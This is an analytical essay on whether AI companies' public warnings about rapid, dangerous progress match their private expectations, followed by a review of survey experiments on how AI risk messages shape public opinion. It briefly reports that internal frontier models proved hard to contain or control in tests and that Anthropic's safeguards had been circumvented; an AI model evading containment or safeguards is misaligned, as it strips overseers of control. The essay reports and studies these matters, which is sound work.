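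The first set came out on 6 September 2026, the same day as "An Alien Mind". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a rapid change. The median researcher used AI coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Before June, all the agents together ran for fewer hours than the human staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 standard workdays for every human one.

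That last figure measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, not how much research they produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a discovery. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. OpenAI itself warned that research would probably speed up by less than these numbers, because computing power and the tasks that AI does badly would hold it back.

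In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) measured success more directly. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. By then the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000.

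The same internal data could support a gradual or a sudden account of progress. If the two reports count spending in the same way, the median researcher's use of AI quadrupled in about two months, or doubled roughly every month. The success rate took seven months to double. Someone at OpenAI could accurately quote the first figure to describe progress as explosive or the second to calm people down, so it makes sense to ask what an executive is measuring before accusing them of hiding something.

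In September OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once. A month after OpenAI announced the intern, its agents still failed to finish most two-to-four-hour tasks alone. These figures are consistent with the claim because the definition allows for human direction. But a reader who hears that a system "can" do several days of research will imagine something more dependable than what OpenAI measured.

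Altman's remark in July that the world was now in the singularity is harder to reconcile with the data. That summer, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers delegated to agents, although agents had just overtaken people in hours worked. Altman never made his meaning precise enough to test. His remark is consistent with the data if "singularity" means that AI is contributing heavily to AI research, but not if it means that AI has taken over that research.

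OpenAI's warnings match its measurements better than its announcements do. In the September report, the company wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety work would keep pace. Pachocki's essay agrees in substance but is far more emotional.

The report also describes how OpenAI acts when it is worried, which may be a better guide to its beliefs than what it writes. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. On 7 August it found early signs that its newest model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and moved work on it into more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%.

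After OpenAI's restrictions reduced the computing power allocated to Astra-class models, researchers used most of the freed computing power for other models. Allocation to those models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI published this result itself and sensibly concluded that anyone who wants to slow AI down has to consider where the freed computing power goes. Its restrictions were real, and it gave something up by imposing them. But even when a company sincerely believes in slowing down, its researchers can continue at nearly the same speed with a different model.

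Published measurements are limited evidence of what developers privately expect. OpenAI chose what to measure and release, and used an AI system to judge whether other AI systems had succeeded. "Researcher" in these reports means anyone in the research organisation, including managers. The figures also describe the recent past, so they don't show what OpenAI privately forecasts. OpenAI has published one dated goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but nobody outside the company knows how likely its leaders think they are to meet it.

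### What employees say

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, and others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

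Neither company's reply, as Axios reported it, contradicted the account. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back.

This report comes closer than the others to describing private opinion, but it doesn't establish whether public statements match what developers expect. We don't know who the employees are or what share of the staff "many" represents, and they are not the executives who make the public statements. If engineers are more frightened than their chief executive appears to be, the chief executive could be hiding something, or they could simply disagree. Six days after the report, Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay and said that no incident had prompted it. Both accounts can be true, since a model can alarm the people testing it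 without causing anything the company would call an incident.

The claim about unreleased models may be the most important part, because it suggests that a shock may be building despite iterative deployment, which is meant to prevent one. Employees and the public could then expect very different things without anybody lying.

Some employees have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction above 10% and said there was no plan yet for preventing it. The State of AI pointed out that most headlines left out his qualification that he considers the risk from current models low and worries about future systems that can improve themselves.

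Hubinger's number falls in or near the range that Amodei has given in public. This is the only question on which we can compare a named employee with the chief executive, and they roughly agree. By contrast, the prospectus mentions concerns "within our organization," which accurately describes people like Coxon and Hubinger but leaves out that the chief executive shares those concerns.

### Emails from OpenAI's early years

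Lawsuits can produce better evidence because they reveal private messages. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI responded by publishing old emails, one of which is about a sudden takeoff.

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman about an article on a "hard", or very fast, takeoff. He accepted that if such a takeoff happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person build the unsafe kind. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk wrote back to agree.

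In its launch announcement three weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to encourage its researchers to publish their work and to share any patents, without saying that this openness might be temporary. The email and the announcement come from nearly the same people and address the same question. The gap between them is real, but it concerns how open OpenAI meant to be rather than how fast it thought AI would advance.

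The email lends some support to OpenAI's later account of its early views on AGI, since it shows that the company's leaders were at least discussing a sudden takeoff in 2016 and letting it influence their plans. But Sutskever was reasoning about what would follow if one happened, and he gave no estimate of how likely that was. OpenAI also chose to publish this email because it helped the company's case in the lawsuit by showing that Musk had agreed to less openness. An email from 2016 cannot show what OpenAI's leaders expected in 2026.

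By contrast, what Amodei said in public in 2017 was very similar to what an adviser he had hired said in private. In July of that year, while an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which AI companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. The same year, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation in which Hedley told OpenAI's executives how a coalition of AI developers might avert a "catastrophic" race.

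Hedley also remembers that Brockman, in response, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, but it shows why "OpenAI" may not have had a single private expectation, since its leaders did not agree with each other.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people explain the warnings more simply as marketing, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful.

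Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that warnings about AI can help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. He points out that AI costs an enormous amount to build and that its business model is still speculative, so investors have to believe they are paying for the most powerful technology in history. Saying that AI could cause extinction makes it sound that powerful. Serazio does not say that the people giving the warnings are lying, since a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising".

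Critics also point to the timing. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, writing that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025 and that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune (2026) remarked that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), Anthropic asked only that companies prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors.

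The timing doesn't prove much. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in early May that Anthropic was promising to publish information of this kind, so the company had the idea before the week of the filing. But it was presumably already planning to sell shares by then. Anthropic issues warnings and raises money so often that the two will repeatedly fall in the same month.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the marketing theory "clearly false". His reply has two main parts.

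He first argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Other people have given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

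Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI before he had a company to promote. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He did not work in technology at the time, OpenAI did not exist, and he would not found Anthropic for more than seven years.

This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell shares, but weaker evidence about what he says now. In 2013 he was worried about whether superintelligence would be safe, and he wasn't predicting what AI agents could do by the following summer. Someone can sincerely hold a belief for years and still choose the most dramatic version of it when money is at stake. His precise and most frightening claims, which give timelines of months rather than decades, all come from when he was running a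 company.

Alexander also doesn't really answer Serazio, because Serazio never claimed that the fear was fake. A doctor may sincerely believe in a treatment and still profit from it, and proving that the belief is sincere wouldn't disprove the profit. There may be a selection effect as well. Many people worried about AI in 2013, and the ones we hear from today include those whose worries turned out to attract investors and talented staff. Commercial success could then have made sincere people with a marketable message more prominent, even if none of them thought about marketing.

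But Serazio's own research counts against part of his theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The commercials show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. If the threat of extinction sold AI to the public, we would expect at least some of them to mention it. When Anthropic addressed investors directly, it toned down the danger and described benefits greater than those of electricity, which counts against the possible reply that the warnings are for investors. Companies don't need such warnings to advertise AI's power, because they can promise cures for disease instead.

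Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This sentence alone is weak evidence, because companies list so many risks in their filings. The more popular version of the theory that warnings are marketing holds that big companies want strict rules only they can meet. That also fits badly with the law Amodei proposed in November, which would let states set stricter rules.

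A different marketing theory fits the evidence better. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by emphasising that it takes safety seriously. If so, Anthropic gains when people worry about AI in general but trust Anthropic in particular. This theory still doesn't easily explain why Anthropic disclosed that people had already got around its safeguards, or that it had failed to notice its own research speeding up. A company selling its own carefulness would not volunteer these facts unless its lawyers insisted.

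### What each explanation predicts

These theories make different predictions, and outsiders can check some of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executives believe their warnings | They gave similar warnings before they had a company | Yes, and Amodei did |
| | Experts without a stake share the concern | Yes, and many do |
| Executives exaggerate to sell AI | Advertisements and prospectuses stress the danger | Yes. The commercials Serazio describes do not, and Anthropic's prospectus is milder than its essays |
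| | Private messages are calmer than public ones | Only through lawsuits or leaks |
| The warnings are sincere and also good for business | Warnings become louder when a company needs money | Yes, by comparing dated warnings with fundraising |
| | Warnings make investors or customers keener | Yes, with experiments or share prices |
| Executives are more worried than they admit | Documents for investors are softer than other statements | Yes, and Anthropic's prospectus is |
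| | Private messages are more alarmed than public ones | Only through lawsuits or leaks |

The evidence is weakest for the theory that executives made up the danger. It is quite good for the view that they are sincere, which fits both of the last two explanations. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the idea that companies understate danger to certain audiences, but this is complicated by the 2 November amendment, in which the company told investors something more urgent than it had to.

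Comparing the timing of warnings with fundraising would not easily show whether the warnings are marketing. AI companies raise money when their models improve, and better models also give their leaders more to worry about, so warnings would cluster around fundraising even if executives ignored the share price. A company that needed money just after a disappointing model would be more informative. If its warnings were marketing, it should keep warning as loudly as before, while sincere executives should sound somewhat less urgent.

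Private messages would be the best evidence of whether public statements match what developers expect, and companies could make them available without waiting for a lawsuit. Once a quarter, senior staff could write down when they expect AI to reach particular capability levels and how likely they think a sudden acceleration is. An outside evaluator could keep the forecasts sealed and publish them a year later alongside the same people's public statements. This would meet all three conditions of the test and would probably reveal less commercially valuable information than OpenAI's reports already do.

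## Experiments that tell people job-replacing AI is near

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he wanted to "jolt people awake". Telling people that powerful AI will arrive soon helps with that only if it makes them more worried, and it changes policy only if their worry leads them to support particular measures. The most direct test so far found little evidence of either effect.

### Three dates for the same forecast

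In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three short texts about "transformative AI", by which they meant AI that takes over people's jobs. In every text, experts predicted that better machine learning and robots could take over many kinds of jobs, including those of nurses, teachers, legal clerks and software engineers. One text dated this to 2026, one to 2030 and one to 2060, while the control group received no timeline.

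Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about losing work. They also said whether they supported limits on automation, more money for AI research, job retraining and a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody.

Menon and Zhang found that giving people an earlier date for job-replacing AI, such as 2026 rather than 2060, generally did not raise their concern about job loss or their support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, readers of the three texts were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same.

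UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the effect of timelines inconsistently. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The later statement fits the paper's abstract better.

The result is strange if readers were reacting to the date, because a 50-year-old who took the survey will be 86 in 2060. They may instead have reacted to the news that experts expected AI to replace nurses and software engineers at all. That would also explain why the combined texts raised concern, since comparing them with the control group measures the effect of the whole forecast, not just its date.

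The result also doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. For example, if the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and the 2026 text raised it by 0.08, only the 2060 effect would be statistically significant in a survey of this size. But the difference of 0.04 could easily be chance.

### What the null result can exclude

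A study that finds no significant effect may have shown that the effect is tiny, or it may have been too small to see it. To tell which, we need to know how much two groups would differ by luck alone. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and the standard error of the difference between two of them, in standard deviations, was

*√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057*

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.11. The true effect would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.16, for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The table converts this into percentage points for a yes-or-no question that half of people answer "yes".

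| True effect in standard deviations | Change in support | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 0.10 | 5 points | 42% |
| 0.16 | 8 points | 80% |
| 0.20 | 10 points | 94% |

An experiment of this size would fail to detect a five-point increase in support for a law more than half the time, even though a campaign that achieved that increase would be a success by most political standards.

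The range of plausible true effects also depends on the measured difference between two groups. If that difference is exactly zero, the true effect is probably no larger than 0.11 in either direction. A measured difference of 0.10 is not significant either, but the true effect could plausibly be as large as 0.21. Someone who knows only that a result was not significant can therefore rule out effects above roughly 0.22, or 11 points of support, but not smaller ones.

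These figures may change with the actual group sizes and with covariates, which are characteristics such as age or education that researchers adjust for. If covariates explained a quarter of the variation in people's answers, the margin would shrink from 0.11 to about 0.10. Combining the readers of all three texts into one group would shrink it more, to about 0.09, with 1,830 readers compared against 610 people in the control group.

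The experiment is good evidence that telling people that job-replacing AI is near does not greatly increase support for a basic income. It does not show whether support rises by a few points, which is about as much as anyone should expect from one short text.

### Why a nearer date might not matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, you are thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory treats distance in space, social distance and unlikelihood the same way as distance in time. Applied to AI, it implies that people would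 think of job loss in 2060 as a general idea about the future of work, and of job loss in 2026 in terms of practical problems such as paying next year's rent.

The theory itself is in some doubt. Calderon and colleagues tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. When they repeated a well-known 1998 experiment, distance in time made people think more abstractly by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project that defends the theory, attributes the weak results to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing descriptions of distance. It also reports a new replication in which time did have an effect.

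If a date's effect on how concretely people think is only 0.08, Menon and Zhang had little chance of detecting a change in policy views that came only through concreteness. That change would be even smaller than 0.08, and detecting an effect of 0.08 with 80% power already requires about 2,450 people in each group, roughly Menon and Zhang's entire sample.

The theory probably does not predict more support in the first place. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that making a threat seem closer should change how people decide, without in itself making them more willing to act. In two experiments, people who thought of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when deciding what to support, and people who thought of it as close relied more on their fear. If people respond to AI the same way, a near date could make frightened people keener on regulation and calm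 people less keen, with no change in the average. Researchers could check this by testing whether fear predicts policy support more strongly among those who read the earlier date.

A simpler explanation is that people didn't believe the date. In March 2024 it took some imagination to think that AI would replace nurses within two years, and Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. According to UC Merced, the texts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would occur. The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling people a date more than the effect of convincing them of it. If one reader in five accepted the date, and those readers' support for retraining rose by half a standard deviation, average support would rise by only 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers would probably have missed this, even though the effect on the people they persuaded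 was large.

Menon and Zhang also describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". Someone who has already decided that machines always create new jobs, or that their own job is safe, may read any forecast without changing their mind. The averages would look the same if people didn't believe the forecast date. A more trusted source could overcome that disbelief, but it would not change a fixed view. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the experts.

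Finally, people may believe the date but see no connection between it and the proposed remedy. A voter who thinks a basic income would discourage work has the same objection whether the predicted date is 2026 or 2060. A near date could even count against retraining, which takes years and is of little use if AI will soon do the new job too. Zhang's earlier paper, *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), gives this explanation some support. It describes three experiments in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. According to a later summary by the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, workers did update their beliefs about automation, so disbelief can't fully explain why their policy views didn't change.

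### Telling workers about their own occupation

For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. They first asked each person how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%.

About half the sample then received no information. The others saw a percentage risk for their own occupation and how it compared with the answer they had just given. If the figure was 45%, it was bad news by 25 points for a worker who had said 20%, and good news by 15 points for one who had said 60%. The figures came from a 2020 survey in which other workers had guessed their own risk. Some participants were told that the number reflected the opinions of people in similar jobs, and others that it came from a study by expert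 economists at Oxford, who had analysed that survey. The stated source made no clear difference.

Bad news made people want more redistribution. Golin and Rauh measured this with an index that included taxes on income and robots, unemployment benefits, early retirement and a basic income. Every 100 points of bad news raised the index by 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.43. Few people get news that bad, and by the same estimate a 30-point surprise would raise the index by about 0.07 standard deviations, less than half the smallest effect Menon and Zhang could reliably detect. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Golin and Rauh also had more people in each group and knew how surprising the information was to each person.

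The effects were clearest among workers who were told a number at least 50 points above their own estimate. They wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher, and roughly doubled the basic income they thought everyone should get. They also rated themselves 9 points more likely to join or stay in a union. But they were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, and apparently did not think a new career would protect them.

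Golin and Rauh also show that a simple correlation can mislead. In the control group, workers who saw no risk of losing their job to a machine wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who were certain of losing it wanted about a third, a gap of 18 points or more. In the experiment, 100 points of bad news raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points on average. The effect of real fear could be larger, since some workers may not have believed the number. Still, much of the gap probably reflects other differences between fearful and confident people. A poll in which worried people favour a policy is therefore poor evidence that worrying more people would increase support for it.

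This experiment makes fixed views a less convincing explanation, at least for people who learn something unexpected about their own job. It didn't test whether a nearer date would have the same effect. Everyone answered the question about the same ten-year period, and the workers learned only that the risk was higher or lower than they had thought.

### A politician's statement and a petition

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) varied whether AI sounded good or bad for the economy. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. All but a control group read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted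 worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. People had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, so they read it more carefully than most voters read a speech.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. On the same question, Menon and Zhang's survey would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 6.7 points, but only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect of 2.6 points.

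The pessimistic statement gave readers a remedy as well as a threat, which may be why it succeeded where a date alone failed. But it raised demand for action in general much more than support for particular laws. When people chose from a list of nine policies, all three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similarly small amounts. The exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement supported more than readers of the optimistic one did.

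The statements also produced no significant differences in how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. People who read the pessimistic one still wanted politicians to act, presumably because they worried about other workers or the economy. Personal fear is therefore not the only thing that can raise demand for intervention.

Battiston and colleagues also gave people a chance to act. They wrote three real petitions on Change.org, one to match each statement, and asked whether people would sign one. In the control group, 45% said yes. The optimistic statement reduced this share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement, which had raised demand for government action the most, made no significant difference.

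Across the whole sample, nearly 43% of people said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could measure the statements' effects only on stated intentions. The gap suggests that survey answers greatly overstate how many people will act, even when acting takes a couple of clicks.

The researchers resurveyed 2,991 participants about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. They note that much had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error was around five points, so half of the original 6.7-point effect could have persisted undetected.

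### Near is not the same as sudden

None of these experiments tested whether people react differently to gradual and sudden progress. Menon and Zhang varied the speed of AI progress, Golin and Rauh varied personal exposure, and Battiston and colleagues varied whether the effects were good or bad. AI could replace most workers in 2060 after 36 years of small improvements, or after 35 years of little progress and one sudden advance.

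A near date may still imply sudden progress. A reader in March 2024 who knew that chatbots could not do a nurse's job, then read that AI might replace nurses by 2026, could reasonably infer that AI would have to improve dramatically before then. The 2026 text did not clearly alarm readers, which is weak evidence that an implied jump isn't especially frightening, though people who doubted the date would have doubted the jump too.

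All three studies also predate today's AI systems, and Golin and Rauh's predates ChatGPT. People have since seen AI agents do work that was only forecast in 2024, so they may find a near date easier to believe. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026) that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Golin and Rauh's average of 35% over ten years equals only about 8% over two if the risk is the same every year, although the two surveys asked different questions.

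The public still expects slower progress than experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that began in April 2026. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median member of the public expected this in 2037. A warning that job-replacing AI is near could still surprise people, but they also have a reason to doubt it. Anyone who repeated Menon and Zhang's experiment today with an equally near date would have to write "2028", and some readers would remember earlier forecasts of 2026.

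## Experiments with catastrophic, hopeful and everyday-harm messages

People who warn about AI differ on what harm they expect and when they expect it. Some warn that AI could wipe out humanity, others that it will take jobs or harm children, and either group may add that the harm can be prevented. Several teams have tested how these choices affect readers, and their results seem to conflict.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

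Critics often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords also thought such fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

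Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI distracts people from its present harms. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

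Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Only the June experiment included all three questions.

The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale, also used in June, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance if the headlines had no effect.

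If the same headlines distracted readers from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. In February, readers instead rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms on a five-point scale. The strongest support for the critics came in May, when readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The same comparison in June, with more people, showed a rise of 0.11 points. The June figures imply a margin of error of just under 0.3 points, so they are evidence against any fall larger than about 0.2 points.

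A few headlines about extinction therefore don't make people forget about bias or job losses. Participants also considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though a catastrophe for humanity would be far worse than a biased hiring tool. Perhaps many people didn't take the question literally and gave a high number to anything that sounded bad.

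The critics' claim is more plausible for institutions, because a parliament has to divide limited time between dangers, while a survey participant can rate them all as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes a similar distinction. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but considers the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention an open question. Hoes also qualified the result, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

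Some critics also argue that extinction warnings feed hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why warnings, hype and investment all rose. ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. If so, the warnings and the hype would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

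Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives no results for either. Their published evidence is about risk perception, so it doesn't show whether extinction warnings win support for a law.

### Fear, hope and the belief that a measure would work

A master's student at the University of Oxford asked about policy in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the others read one of three articles the student had written. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused them or people lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

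The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk of an existential catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

To measure support for regulation, the student asked whether a federal agency should oversee AI the way the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that an article about catastrophic risk can raise support for a regulator, but only weak evidence that a hopeful article raises it most.

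The student's explanation for the hint is more interesting than the hint itself. People who had read the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would be effective, and they found the article more credible. Psychologists call the belief that a measure would work efficacy. A rough model shows why it might matter as much as fear. Suppose somebody expects an amount of harm *d* from AI and thinks a law would prevent a share *e* of it. The benefit they expect from the law is

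*d × e*

In an invented example, a reader starts with a *d* of 10 and an *e* of 0.1, so the expected benefit is 1. A frightening article that doubles *d* without changing *e* raises the benefit to 2. A hopeful article that raises *d* only to 14, but persuades the reader that the law would prevent 30% of the harm, raises the benefit to 4.2. A less frightening text could therefore win more support. It would still need to cause some fear, because a reader who expects no harm would see no benefit in a law that prevents it.

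The model may also explain why the fearful article won more support for a pause. People can doubt that a government agency would understand AI well enough to make it safe, but few would doubt that a six-month pause would halt development for that long. Support for a pause would then depend mostly on how much danger people see. Readers who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause, perhaps because they thought people were already solving the problem.

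In the Oxford study, people who had read only about the dangers of AI were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risks and talk about them. The results don't show the avoidance described by protection motivation theory, which *The impact of risk perception on perceived benefits of generative artificial intelligence* applies to students' use of AI. According to the theory, people who see a serious threat and no good way to cope with it tend to avoid the subject.

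The evidence for efficacy is also weaker than the evidence for fear, because the student randomly assigned the articles but not the belief that regulation works, and people who already like regulation will probably say that it works. The student acknowledged other weaknesses, including testing too many things without firm hypotheses. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) points in the same direction. It found that support for legal regulation depended largely on whether people thought existing policies were adequate, and that knowing about European AI rules did not directly translate into support. But that study only measured which opinions go together. A better test would give everybody the same frightening article and tell a random half about a similar law that had worked.

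### Optimism about AI is not hope about safety

"Hopeful" can mean two things in this research. The Oxford article expressed hope that people could prevent a catastrophe. Other researchers have tested texts that are optimistic about AI itself, which give readers less reason to want rules.

Researchers funded by Georgia State University tested optimistic and pessimistic messages about AI in an experiment published in Science Communication. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words. The optimistic version promised better medical diagnosis, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The pessimistic version covered the same topics but warned of mostly everyday harms, including errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write.

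On seven-point scales, the negative article worsened people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and lowered support for developing it by 0.67. It raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The positive article improved expectations by 0.40 points and had no significant effect on support for regulation. The negative article changed expectations about four times as much as support for regulation. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman found a similar pattern for hospitals and drinking water.

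The true gap between the groups could differ somewhat from the measured one, because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it may have kept more of its impatient participants.

In two other experiments, optimism about AI had the opposite effect. A positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation, and the optimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' study reduced the share of people who wanted government to intervene. The effect of an optimistic message may depend on what it is optimistic about, so the Oxford study is not enough to conclude that such messages generally increase support for regulation.

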